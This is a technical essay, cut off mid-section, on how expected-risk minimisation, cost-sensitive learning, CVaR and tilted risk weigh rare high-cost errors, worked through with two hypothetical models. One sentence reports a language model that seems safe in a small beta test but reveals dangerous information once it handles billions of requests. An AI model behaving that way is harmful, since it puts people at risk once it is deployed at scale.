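# Average, worst-case and stratified risk: how statistical learning weighs rare, high-stakes inputs

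## Loss, risk and rare inputs

Statistical learning is the branch of statistics and computer science that studies how to choose a predictive rule from examples. Spam filters, programs that read handwritten postcodes and large language models are all made by some version of the same procedure, in which someone collects examples, scores candidate rules on them and keeps a rule that scores well. The score is nearly always an average, so each kind of input counts in proportion to its frequency. Researchers disagree about whether that is the right weight for an input that appears once in 100,000 cases if a mistake on it does great harm.

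Most textbooks share the formulation Vapnik gave in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*. A generator draws inputs at random from a fixed but unknown probability distribution, the input distribution. A supervisor supplies the correct answer to each input. A learning machine can compute any of a set of candidate functions, or models, and the task is to choose the one whose answers best approximate the supervisor's.

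"Best" needs a measure, and the loss provides it. A loss function L assigns a number to one output on one input, higher being worse. The simplest choice for sorting things into classes is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. For predicting a quantity such as a price, the usual choice is the squared gap between prediction and truth. The expected risk of a model h is its loss averaged over the input distribution:

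R(h) = E[L(h(x), y)]

Here x is an input, y the correct answer to it, h(x) the model's output, and E the average over cases, weighted by their probability. With the 0-or-1 loss, expected risk is the probability of an error.

Nobody can compute R(h) directly because the input distribution is unknown, but a developer can compute the average loss over a training sample. This average is called the empirical risk, and empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the model for which it is lowest. Vapnik (1999) points out in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* that least squares and maximum likelihood, the classical methods for fitting curves and probability distributions, are both cases of ERM. An earlier paper by Vapnik gives an example that uses handwritten and printed digits from a US Postal database. A neural network trained by ERM on 9,709 examples misread 5.1% of the digits in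 a test on 2,007 others, where people misread about 2.5%. Each misread digit counts equally towards that 5.1%, however important the mail was.

### Why the average became the standard

Much of the case for averaging rests on the law of large numbers, the theorem that the average of many independent draws settles near its expected value. For any one model, the empirical risk on a large enough sample is therefore close to the expected risk. ERM needs more than this, because it picks a model after looking at the sample and might pick one that did well there by luck. Vapnik shows that, for bounded losses, ERM reliably approaches the best available expected risk exactly when the gap between empirical and expected risk closes for all the candidate models together. He calls this a worst-case analysis, but the worst case is over candidate models, and each model's risk is still an average over inputs.

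By the same law, an operator who uses a trained model a very large number of times can expect a total loss close to the number of uses multiplied by the expected risk, so a lower expected risk means a lower total loss. Both arguments have conditions. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, observes that any real deployment is a finite sample. If a hospital uses a diagnostic model on a handful of patients, their losses may be far above the expected risk, even if no other model would do better on that measure. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, stresses that learning theory's guarantees hold only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data, while developers often assemble their data from whatever sources they can find, including data collected for other purposes.

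Holland and Tanabe (2021), in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, trace expected loss from the eighteenth-century letters of the Bernoullis and Gabriel Cramer, through the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built on axioms about preference, to the statistician Abraham Wald, who from 1939 treated statistical inference as a kind of decision and called its expected loss "risk". Machine learning came to expected loss through a narrower question. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a classifier of the late 1950s, makes no errors on its training data whenever that is possible for a machine of its kind, so theorists next asked how often it would err on new data. Each answer is either right or wrong, so the loss is either 0 or 1, and its mean determines its whole distribution. The average therefore lost no information for the question that Vapnik and Chervonenkis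 took up in 1971. Later theorists applied the same criterion to losses of every sort, where two models with the same mean can have very different distributions of loss.

Holland and Tanabe conclude that, convenience and precedent aside, there is no reason in principle to stop at the mean. That seems a little hasty given the history they have just told, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, if they are right, provide a principled argument for using an expected value. But that argument concerns the expected value of a quantity that already reflects how good or bad each outcome is, and a loss function chosen because it was easy to optimise may not reflect that.

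### Rarity, loss and cost

Complaints about averaging tend to arrive in the form "rare, catastrophic failures", and the phrase packs together several properties that need not go together.

A rare input is simply an input of low probability. Most are harmless, such as a customer's letter to a bank written in rhyming couplets. In *Resilient Radio Access Networks*, a study of how mobile networks might survive natural disasters and other shocks, Matthiesen, Dekorsy and Popovski (2025) dismiss rare events that disrupt nothing as negligible. Rarity does, however, limit the evidence a model can learn from. Varshney explains that the training sample may contain nothing from regions of low probability, and there the model's behaviour depends entirely on its inductive bias, the built-in tendency of a learning method to extend patterns in one way and not another. This happens whether or not mistakes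 in those regions matter to anyone.

A large loss is a high value of L, and it can occur even on the most common input. If one in ten handwritten 7s looks like a 1, a postcode reader may have its highest losses on ordinary mail. A model's highest losses, on whichever inputs they occur, form the tail of the loss. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) call a model with a low mean error and a heavy upper tail unsafe for uses such as medical decision support and driving. Under the 0-or-1 loss, however, every error has the same loss, so the tail consists of errors in general, and examining it will not identify the ones that hurt people.

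The loss may or may not reflect the harm an error does. Varshney objects that the standard loss measures only an abstract discrepancy between the predicted answer and the true one, whereas the same discrepancy can do severe harm for some inputs and trivial harm for others. He accepts ordinary risk minimisation for choosing the top news story on a web page, where this hardly matters, but not for medical diagnosis or prison sentencing. According to Holland and Tanabe, Wald introduced his loss, which he called a weight function, because different errors may differ in importance. Scoring every error as 1 ignores the differences the function was meant to capture.

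Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that excellent average performance can hide rare but severe failures, and that when a model scores 99.9% on a benchmark, the 0.1% of failed cases are more informative than the score. This is a fair description of how people report results, but it doesn't explain why the severe failures disappeared from view. There are three possible explanations, and only the third would be a fault in averaging itself. The benchmark may have contained none of the relevant inputs. It may have contained them but counted a disaster as one error among others. Or it may have recorded the disaster at its full severity, and the average may still have given it too little weight.

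### A running example

Suppose a model receives two kinds of input. Hazard inputs have probability 1 in 100,000, and the rest are routine. An error on a routine input causes 1 unit of harm, and an error on a hazard input causes 100. A developer choosing between two models scores them with the 0-or-1 loss, which counts errors. Model A is slightly better on routine inputs, while Model B is far better on hazard inputs.

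| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on routine inputs | 1% | 1.1% |
| Error rate on hazard inputs | 50% | 1% |
| Overall error rate | 1.0005% | 1.1000% |
| Expected routine errors in a billion inputs | 9,999,900 | 10,999,890 |
| Expected hazard errors in a billion inputs | 5,000 | 100 |

Of every 100,000 inputs, on average 99,999 are routine and one is a hazard. Model A makes 999.99 routine errors and 0.5 hazard errors, a total of 1,000.49. Model B makes 1,099.989 routine errors and 0.01 hazard errors, a total of 1,099.999, so a developer who counts errors picks A.

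Model A fails on half of the hazard inputs, which adds 0.0005 of a percentage point to its error rate. If it failed on all of them, its overall rate would be 1.0010%, still well below the other model's. The hazard inputs together can change the rate by at most a thousandth of a percentage point, while the models differ by a hundred times that on routine inputs. The error rate also does not record the stated cost of 100, so raising that cost to a million would change neither model's rate.

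Over a billion inputs, A fails on 5,000 hazard inputs and B fails on 100. A billion is a realistic number. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a model that gives safe responses throughout a small beta test but reveals dangerous information once it is processing billions of requests. A test of 10,000 inputs from the distribution in the example would most likely include no hazard inputs.

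Whether B is the better model depends on how much harm each kind of error does, since B makes 4,900 fewer hazard errors but 999,990 more routine ones. Real developers do not know the exact probability of a hazard or either model's exact error rate on hazards. The example supplies these figures, so the only question left is how to weigh them.

### The question in dispute

The worry has a modest version and a sweeping one. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a research agenda for predicting failures too rare to find by search, makes the modest claim that training for average-case performance "can fail to meaningfully control the probability of tail events" that do significant harm. Its example is an AI assistant that is generally safe but would cause a catastrophe if it even once suggested the wrong sort of action. Because this claim is about what training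 does to a model, a person could accept it and still think that expected risk, calculated with the right losses, ranks finished models correctly.

Matthiesen and colleagues go much further, claiming that a system whose designers minimise expected risk will not specifically prepare for extremely rare events "regardless of the choice of L". Their proof keeps the loss function L fixed and shows that as the probability of a set of events shrinks towards zero, so does the set's contribution to the expected risk. The mathematics is correct but does not prove the conclusion, because a hazard that can actually happen has a definite probability above zero, and a designer who knows that probability can choose a loss large enough to make up for it. In the example, a loss of 100,000 on each hazard error would offset the rarity. Their stronger argument is that designers do not know the probability and,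 for events nobody has anticipated, do not know what to assign the loss to. This ignorance of the distribution would also be a problem for criteria other than expected risk.

So the question is whether judging a model by its expected risk discounts catastrophic failures, or whether it weighs them properly so long as the loss records what they cost and the data contain enough of them to learn from. Four answers are on offer:

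- Cost-sensitive learning keeps the average and sets the losses to the true costs of the different errors.
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) replaces the average over all cases with the average over the worst share of them, a share that, as Löhr and colleagues note, a designer can vary from everything, which gives back the expected risk, down towards the single worst outcome.
- Worst-case risk judges a model by its highest loss on any admissible input, however improbable that input is.
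- Stratified risk keeps a separate average for each named kind of input, much as the safety engineers in Dietterich's account break a system's operating conditions into scenarios and assess the likelihood and severity of each harm, so that no quantity of good routine performance can offset a bad figure for hazards.

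## Expected cost with the true costs

Defenders of the average hold that the only problem is the 0-or-1 loss, which counts a disaster as one error among many and so hides it in the score. They would replace that loss with the actual cost of each error and minimise the mean as before.

Write c for the cost of a hazard error, measured in routine errors. Model A's expected cost per input is then 0.0099999 + 0.000005c, and Model B's is 0.01099989 + 0.0000001c. Over a billion inputs the expected totals are:

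| Cost of one hazard error | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,004,900 | 10,999,990 |
| 100 | 10,499,900 | 11,009,890 |
| 1,000 | 14,999,900 | 11,099,890 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,009,999,900 | 110,999,890 |

Model B adds 999,990 routine errors and avoids 4,900 hazard errors, so it becomes the better model once a hazard error costs more than about 204 routine errors. At the example's cost of 100, Model A is better on this view by about 510,000 units, and a developer who picks B out of dread of hazards does more harm overall. At a cost of a million, hazard errors make up 99.8% of Model A's total cost, even though hazard inputs are still one in 100,000, so it is hard to say that expected cost discounts them.

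### Why the expected value

The simplest reason to rank options by an average is the law of large numbers. Over a billion inputs, Model A's number of hazard errors would seldom differ from the expected 5,000 by more than 200.

Varshney's objection was that a real deployment may be too short for losses to average out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* adds others. The theorem assumes that the trials are independent, and adding up the results assumes that each result's contribution to the total doesn't depend on the others. Even if both assumptions hold, the average is only highly likely, not certain, to be close to the expected value. These weaknesses matter more for rare errors than for common ones. Over 100,000 inputs, Model A's expected number of hazard errors is one half, but a real deployment can't make half an error, and it has about a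 61% chance of making none. If hazards arrive together, as they might in a flood, the errors will come together too. One bad enough error may also close the operator down before its losses can average out.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument needs no repetition. They treat every option as a lottery, meaning a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Using Model A on a single input is a lottery with roughly a 1% chance of a routine error, a 1-in-200,000 chance of a hazard error and otherwise no error. Their axioms, in plain words, place four conditions on a person's preferences:

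- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if Y is at least as good as X, and Z at least as good as Y, then Z is at least as good as X.
- Continuity: if Y lies between X and Z in preference, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Independence: someone who prefers X to Y also prefers a lottery with some chance of X to the same lottery with Y in X's place.

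Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who meets these conditions ranks lotteries as if by the expected value of some utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. Cost here is utility with the sign reversed.

The case for transitivity is the money pump argument, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). A person who prefers Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z will swap X for Y, then Y for Z, and then pay a small fee to swap Z for X, ending up with X again but less money. Completeness is harder to defend, and the entry questions whether everyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. The usual defence of independence is that an outcome that would happen whatever one chose gives no reason to change one's preferences among the other outcomes.

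Under the continuity axiom, saying that a hazard error costs 100 times as much as a routine error means being indifferent between a certain routine error and a 1% chance of a hazard error. The independence axiom then lets us multiply each cost by its probability. A critic who accepts both axioms and the figure of 100 therefore contradicts himself if he still complains that choosing Model A undervalues the hazard. His preference for Model B implies that he puts the cost at 204 or more, and he should state his figure so that the developer can use it.

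This is the strongest argument for the average, but it holds only for costs that measure how bad outcomes are in this sense. Risk analysts often use a cruder measure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), a 1975 American study of reactor safety introduced the use of "risk" for probability multiplied by severity, and analysts commonly measure severity by the number of people killed. The axioms don't imply that a thousand deaths in one accident are exactly a thousand times as bad as one death. Daniel Bernoulli made a similar point about money in 1738: a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, and a pauper may not, because the same coins are worth different amounts to them. If a large disaster is worse than the sum of its deaths, the cost should reflect that before anyone takes an average. Expected utility is still the prevailing theory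 of rational choice, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) counts risk aversion among four major challenges to it.

### From costs to a decision threshold

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, turned the principle into a rule that a classifier can follow. It starts from a cost matrix, a table with a row for each possible prediction, a column for each possible truth, and the cost of each combination in the cells. Write c(i, j) for the cost of predicting class i when the truth is class j. A reasonable matrix makes a wrong answer cost more than the right one in each column. For any input, the classifier should give the answer with the lowest expected cost, using its estimate of how probable each class is. With two classes, 0 and 1, that means predicting class 1 whenever its probability is at least

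p* = [c(1,0) − c(0,0)] / [c(1,0) − c(0,0) + c(0,1) − c(1,1)]

If correct answers have zero cost, the threshold p* is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a miss. When those two costs are equal, the threshold is 0.5, which an ordinary classifier uses by default.

Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing an honest one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. If the bank approves the payment, it loses the full amount if the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% of it if the payment is honest. For a payment of $1,000, refusing an honest customer is therefore $40 worse than approving, and approving a fraud is $1,020 worse than refusing. The bank should refuse when the probability of fraud is above 40 / (40 + 1,020), or 3.8%, so it should turn down a payment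 that is 96% likely to be honest. For a payment of $100, the threshold rises to 15.5%.

The same arithmetic works for much rarer events. Suppose one input in 100,000 is a hazard, and a developer puts a filter in front of the model to divert suspected hazards to a person. Diverting a routine input costs 1, and letting a hazard through costs 100. The filter should then divert an input when its probability of being a hazard exceeds 1/101, which takes evidence that multiplies the odds of a hazard about a thousandfold. If letting a hazard through costs a million instead, the threshold falls to about one in a million. That is below the base rate, so the filter should divert every input unless something about it makes a hazard much less likely than usual. Minimizing expected cost can therefore give rare events so much weight that an operator may find the result intolerable.

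Elkan also warns that people write cost matrices carelessly. The matrix supplied with a widely used set of German credit data charged 5 for lending to a defaulter, 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for the two right decisions. But refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so the two entries for a refusal must be equal. The error doesn't change the decision on any one applicant, since under either version the bank should refuse when the probability of default exceeds 1/6, but it makes the total costs wrong. Elkan compares a bank that has one customer in each of the four cells of the matrix with a bank whose four customers all repay. Their results differ by 8, but the faulty matrix gives a difference of 6.

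### Putting the costs into training

A threshold corrects a finished classifier. The costs can also go into the training loss, and Bianca Zadrozny, John Langford and Naoki Abe worked out the general form in *Cost-Sensitive Learning by Cost-Proportionate Example Weighting* (2003). They weight each training example by the cost of getting it wrong. If D is the original distribution and D′ is the distribution obtained by multiplying each example's probability by its cost c and rescaling, then

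expected cost under D = (mean of c under D) × (error rate under D′)

The mean of c doesn't depend on the model, so the model with the lowest error rate on the weighted data also has the lowest expected cost on the original data. For learning methods that cannot use weights, the three researchers drew a subsample, keeping each example with probability proportional to its cost.

In the running example, a cost of 100 raises the share of hazard inputs in the weighted data from one in 100,000 to about one in 1,000, and a cost of 100,000 raises it to half. However, the weights add no information. If a sample of 100,000 inputs contains a single hazard input, that example accounts for half the training loss at the higher cost, and the model will learn its peculiarities.

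Developers used a rougher version of the method, duplicating rare examples or discarding common ones, before Elkan published the general formula for doing it correctly. His formula moves a classifier's threshold from the built-in 0.5 to p* by multiplying the number of common-class examples by p* / (1 − p*). For the filter above, that means keeping one routine example in 100. But Elkan argued against relying on this method, because changing the proportions has little effect on some classifiers. A Bayesian classifier learns each class separately, so new proportions change only its estimate of how common each class is. They also hardly affect how decision trees choose their branches. Elkan recommends training on the data as they come and then applying the costs to the classifier's probability estimates. Whether weights alter what a trained neural network does is a separate empirical question.

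Elkan's recommendation depends on accurate probability estimates. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats the features of an input as unrelated within each class, tends to give estimates too close to 0 or 1, though it still ranks inputs in roughly the right order. A threshold of 1/101 is therefore unreliable for these estimates, and Elkan advises finding one that works by testing on data. The decision-tree program C4.5 simplifies a tree after growing it, and when all classes but one are rare, it often reduces the tree to a single rule that assigns every input to the common class. Every input then gets the same score, so no threshold can separate the rare classes from the common one.

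*Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal* (Maloof, 2003) compared resampling the data, moving the threshold and adjusting the cost matrix in one domain. All three produced classifiers on the same ROC curve, which plots the share of real cases a classifier catches against its false alarm rate. In that domain, the methods changed how readily the classifier raised an alarm but did not make it better at telling the two classes apart. With the correct costs, a developer can choose the best available compromise, but getting something like Model B's 1% error rate on hazards may require better data or a better model.

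### How serious a mistake would be

The philosopher Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, made the same argument about science as a whole almost half a century before Elkan's formula. He argued that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be. Someone checking that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient should demand far more confidence than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had not required a higher one.

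Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk, and Elkan's threshold is a way to calculate how much of it to take. The filter "accepts" that an input is routine when the probability of a hazard is below 1/101, and a graver hazard lowers that figure. A classifier with a threshold of 0.5 applies the same standard to every input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a suspected defect in an aircraft engine, where nearly everyone agrees that it is better to delay a sound aircraft than to fly a faulty one. It adds that two different standards may properly apply to the same evidence. Inconclusive signs that a new chemical is toxic may be too weak to include in a textbook but strong enough to justify protective measures.

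Some of Rudner's opponents replied that scientists need only report how probable a hypothesis is and can leave the decision to others. Elkan recommends a similar division of labour, in which the classifier estimates probabilities and the user supplies the costs. Rudner answered his opponents that reporting a probability of p already means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p. His answer works well against a single reported figure, which is what most classifiers give in practice. A filter that puts the chance of a hazard at one in 10,000 may have been trained on only three hazard inputs, and how far to trust that estimate depends on what happens if it is wrong. Rudner's answer works less well against someone who reports how uncertain the estimate is and includes that uncertainty in the calculation.

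### When nobody knows the cost

A practical objection is that nobody can quantify the cost of a catastrophe. The costs of ordinary errors are often on record, and Elkan's *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (2001), a newsletter reply to a reader's question, cites his work with Zadrozny on estimating unknown costs and probabilities together from data. A disaster that has never happened has no such records, and people who agree about the facts may still disagree about how bad it would be.

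A rough range for the cost of a hazard error is often enough to choose between models. Model B is the better choice than Model A if a hazard error costs more than 204 routine ones, so people whose estimates run from 1,000 to a million would all choose B. If the range includes values on both sides of 204, either choice could be wrong, but wrongly choosing A can lose far more. Wrongly choosing B loses at most 999,990 units over a billion inputs, even if hazard errors cost nothing. Wrongly choosing A loses 48 million units if a hazard error costs 10,000, and the loss keeps growing with that cost, without an upper limit.

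Someone willing to assign probabilities to the possible values of c needs only their mean to compare the models, because expected cost is linear in c. If there is a 90% chance that a hazard error costs 50 and a 10% chance that it costs 5,000, the mean is 545 and Model B has the lower expected cost, although the cost of a hazard error is probably below 204. This method is simple, but it lets a small chance of an enormous cost determine the choice. It also treats a dispute about values as uncertainty about a fact, when more data would not resolve a disagreement between two hospital trustees who assign different costs to a death.

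In *Class-Weighted Classification*, Xu, Dan and colleagues (2020) found that a classifier trained for one set of weights but judged by another suffers an extra loss that no amount of training data removes. This loss is at most proportional to the gap between the two decision thresholds multiplied by the share of inputs whose probability falls between them. If the filter's developer assumed a cost of 100 and the true cost was 1,000, the filter would misjudge only inputs with a hazard probability between about 0.1% and 1%. The error in the cost matters little if such inputs are very rare. They also found that their guarantee for a class-weighted classifier weakens as the weights grow, so giving a rare class a very large weight makes the learned rule less dependable.

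Their remedy is to choose a set of plausible weights and minimise the robust risk, which is the weighted risk under whichever weights in the set are worst for the model. They tried two such sets on Covertype, a forest-cover dataset with seven classes. Ordinary training gave an error rate of 32.8% overall and 51.1% on the worst class. Weighting all classes equally, the usual method for imbalanced data, raised these to 37.7% and 53.3%. A set with one cap on every class's weight gave 33.8% and 50.4%, and a set with higher caps for rarer classes gave 39.8% and 49.1%.

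These are small gains, and the last of them lowers the error rate on the worst class by two points while raising overall error by seven. When Xu and colleagues widened the set to allow weights as high as 100, the error rate on the worst class rose to 54.7%, higher than with ordinary training. A developer who uses robust weights still has to decide which costs are plausible enough to guard against, though this takes less precision than naming a single figure.

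## Weighting the worst share of losses

At the running example's cost of 100, Model A has the lower expected cost, even though it fails on half of all hazards. Some researchers hold that a model's worst losses deserve more weight than their probability times their cost, so they average over those losses alone. The idea comes from finance, where a bank's survival depends more on its bad weeks than on its typical ones.

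### Value at risk and CVaR

If all the cases a model might encounter are sorted by loss, the value at risk (VaR) is the loss at the boundary of the worst share, α. More exactly, it is the lowest number that the loss exceeds in no more than a share α of cases. The conditional value at risk (CVaR), often called expected shortfall in finance, is the average loss within that worst share.

VaR marks where the tail starts but does not measure how large the losses in it are. Model A errs on about 1% of inputs, and almost all of these errors are routine, so its VaR at α = 0.1% is 1. If the loss from a hazard error were a million instead of 100, the VaR would still be 1, but the CVaR at the same α would rise from about 1.5 to about 5,000.

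Holland and Tanabe write CVaR as the average of all losses at or above the VaR, as do Meng and Gower (2023) in *A Model-Based Method for Minimizing CVaR and Beyond*. Both papers assume for this purpose that losses vary continuously, and the formula can fail when losses are tied. In the running example, losses take only the values 0, 1 and 100. At α = 5% the VaR is 0 and no loss is below it, so the formula would return the ordinary mean. The general definition counts only as many of the tied cases as fit into the share α.

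### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

In 2000 R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published a formula that gives the CVaR without any sorting:

CVaR_α(L) = min over t of { t + E[(L − t)₊] / α }

L is the loss on a random case, and t is a cutoff that can be any number. The term (L − t)₊ is the excess over the cutoff, which equals L − t if that is positive and 0 otherwise.

The variable t works like money set aside before the loss is known. This reserve costs its full amount in every case, and each unit of loss beyond it costs 1/α. Raising the reserve by one unit costs 1 and saves 1/α whenever the loss exceeds t, so it saves P(L > t)/α on average. The increase is worthwhile as long as the loss exceeds t in more than a share α of cases, so the best reserve is the VaR. The second term then adds the average excess over the VaR within the tail, which makes the total equal to the average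 loss in the tail.

For Model A at α = 0.1%, a reserve of 0 gives a total of 10.5 and a reserve of 100 gives 100. A reserve of 1 gives 1 + (0.000005 × 99)/0.001 = 1.495. This is the minimum, so it is the CVaR.

For any given t, the formula is an ordinary average, so a developer can train the model and adjust the cutoff together, one example at a time. In the simplest such method, described by Meng and Gower, an example with a loss below the current cutoff leaves the model unchanged and lowers the cutoff by a small step. An example with a loss above the cutoff changes the model by 1/α times the usual amount and raises the cutoff by (1 − α)/α such steps. With α = 5%, the cutoff goes up by 19 steps or down by one, so it settles where only one example in 20 lies above it and changes the model.

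This makes training slow. Meng and Gower bound how far the method can be from the best solution after a given number of steps. Even with a well-chosen step size, this bound grows roughly in proportion to 1/α. Moving from α = 5% to α = 0.1% takes about 2,500 times as many steps for the same guarantee. The bound assumes convex losses, which neural networks do not have, so it is only a rough guide for them. Meng and Gower's own method allows a wider choice of step sizes and adapts to the scale of the losses, but it still leaves the model unchanged on examples whose losses are well below the cutoff.

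### How small the share has to be

The CVaR of the two models in the running example, with a hazard error costing 100, depends heavily on α:

| Worst share α | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the mean) | 0.0105 | 0.0110 |
| 5% | 0.210 | 0.220 |
| 1% | 1.050 | 1.001 |
| 0.1% | 1.495 | 1.010 |
| 0.001% | 50.5 | 1.99 |
| 0.00001% | 100 | 100 |

At α = 5%, CVaR ranks the models as the mean does. Neither model errs on more than 1.1% of inputs, so each model's worst 5% of cases includes all its errors, and the rest are correct answers. Each CVaR is then the model's mean loss divided by 0.05, and dividing both means by the same number doesn't change their order. A developer who uses the customary 5% to protect against hazards therefore gets no more protection than the mean provides.

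The order reverses once α falls below about 1.05%. The tail then consists entirely of errors for both models, so Model B's additional routine errors no longer affect the result, and the models differ only in their hazard errors. At α = 0.1%, B is clearly better. Expected loss, with the same values assigned to errors, still favours A, so a developer who prefers B because of its tail is giving the tail more weight than expected loss does.

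α can also be too small. Model B fails on one input in ten million that is a hazard, and if the tail is no larger than that, hazard errors fill it for both models. Each then scores 100, although A makes 50 times as many of them. A developer has to pick α from between these limits, which takes some knowledge of how often the models err and how rare the hazards are.

Even with a sensible α, CVaR ignores errors that fall outside the tail. Suppose a Model C errs on 1% of hazards, like Model B, but on 30% of routine inputs. In a billion inputs, it makes 289 million more routine errors than Model B, but these all fall outside the tail at α = 0.1%, so both models have a CVaR of 1.010. Model C would be much less useful, so the criterion should also give some weight to the mean loss.

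### Coherence

In 1999 Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath proposed four conditions for a sensible measure of risk. They called a measure that meets all of them coherent:

- Monotonicity: if one model's loss is at least as high as another's in every case, its risk is at least as high.
- Translation invariance: adding a fixed amount to the loss in every case adds the same amount to the risk.
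- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every loss by a positive number multiplies the risk by that number.
- Subadditivity: the risk of two losses together is no greater than the sum of their separate risks.

VaR fails the last condition. For example, if two independent machines each have a 4% chance of causing a loss of 100, the VaR of each at α = 5% is 0, because each causes a loss in fewer than 5% of cases. But the chance that at least one causes a loss is 7.84%, so their combined VaR is 100. Checking each machine's VaR separately would therefore miss the risk of running both. The CVaR is 80 for each machine and 103.2 for the pair, which is less than the sum of 160.

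Another measure adds the standard deviation to the mean so that erratic models score worse, but it breaks monotonicity. A model with a loss of 1 in every case has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0, for a total of 1. If its loss drops to 0 in a tenth of cases, the mean falls to 0.9 but the standard deviation rises to 0.3, for a total of 1.2. The measure penalises this improvement because unusually low losses increase the standard deviation just as unusually high ones do. CVaR satisfies monotonicity and the other three conditions.

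Expected cost and the highest possible loss are also coherent risk measures, so coherence is a good reason to prefer CVaR to VaR but not to prefer it to expected cost.

### Spectral and tilted risk

CVaR gives equal weight to every case in the tail and none to the rest. A spectral risk measure lets the weight rise gradually:

ρ(L) = ∫₀¹ W(u) Q_u(L) du

Q_u(L) is the loss that a share u of cases does not exceed, and W is a weighting function that never decreases and averages 1. If W is 1 throughout, the result is the mean. If W is 0 below u = 1 − α and 1/α above it, the result is the CVaR. Other functions mix the two, which fixes the problem with Model C. Half the mean plus half the CVaR at α = 0.1% is 0.510 for Model B, 0.655 for Model C and 0.753 for Model A. Rank-dependent utility, an alternative to expected utility in decision theory, weights outcomes by rank in a similar way.

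Exponentially tilted risk takes a different approach:

T_γ(L) = (1/γ) log E[exp(γL)], with γ > 0

The exponential inflates large losses far more than small ones before averaging, and the logarithm brings the result back to the scale of the losses. As γ approaches zero, tilted risk approaches the mean, and as γ grows, it approaches the highest loss. Holland and Tanabe mention that tilted risk has long been used in risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, and in finance, under the name entropic risk.

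Tilted risk is also a certainty equivalent, the sure loss that someone with an exponential dislike of losses would find as bad as the gamble. Because taking a logarithm does not change the order of two numbers, tilted risk ranks models by an expected cost, the average of exp(γL). With γ = 0.01, this is equivalent to counting a hazard error as about 171 routine errors. That is below the break-even weight of 204, so Model A still wins. With γ = 0.1, the weight is about 209,000 and Model B wins easily. A developer who uses tilted risk is therefore doing cost-sensitive learning with weights set by a formula, and it would be more open to state the weight directly.

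The weight that tilted risk gives to large losses also depends on the unit of loss. Measuring the same losses in pence instead of pounds multiplies them by 100 and can reverse the ranking of models unless the developer adjusts γ to match. Tilted risk is therefore not positively homogeneous, so it is not a coherent risk measure. CVaR doesn't have this problem, since it weights losses by rank, not size.

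### The worst subpopulation

CVaR has a second interpretation, which explains much of its appeal in machine learning. Imagine an adversary who may reweight the cases to make a model look as bad as possible, but may not give any case more than 1/α times its original probability. The adversary's best plan is to put the maximum on the case with the highest loss, then on the next highest, until there is no weight left. With n equally likely cases, the maximum is 1/(αn), which lasts for αn cases. The reweighted average is then the average of the αn highest losses, or the CVaR. In symbols:

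CVaR_α(L) = max over Q of E_Q[L], subject to Q(z) ≤ P(z)/α for every case z

P is the original distribution and Q is the adversary's. The cap ensures that αQ never exceeds P, so P is a mixture of Q, with share α, and some other distribution. Q therefore describes a possible subpopulation that makes up a share α of the whole, and the CVaR is the highest average loss over all such subpopulations.

Minimising conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a case of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the expected loss under the worst distribution in a stated set. Holland and Tanabe note that the set has to stay close to P, the distribution behind the training data, or a sample would carry no information about the other distributions in the set. With CVaR, every distribution in the set is a reweighting of P, so an input that has zero probability under P has zero probability under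 all of them.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Supervised Learning with General Risk Functionals*, use this interpretation to argue for CVaR when nobody has recorded who belongs to a minority in the population. A developer can't measure the model's loss on that minority. But if the minority makes up at least a share α of the population, its average loss cannot exceed the CVaR, so lowering the CVaR lowers the upper limit on the average loss of every such group.

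The running example shows how loose that ceiling can be. Hazards make up 0.001% of inputs. Model A's average loss on them is 50, while its CVaR at α = 0.001% is 50.5. For Model B, the figures are 1 and 1.99. The CVaR is higher because the adversary chooses cases after seeing the losses. It replaces the hazards that the model handled correctly with routine errors, so the worst "subpopulation" is a collection of mistakes with nothing else in common. Members of a real minority share some feature, such as a dialect or a medical condition, and the model will usually get some of them right.

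### When every error has the same loss

The main technical objection to CVaR is that in plain classification it changes nothing. With the 0-or-1 loss, the worst share α of cases contains all the errors if there is room for them, and only errors if there isn't. Therefore

CVaR_α = min(1, error rate / α)

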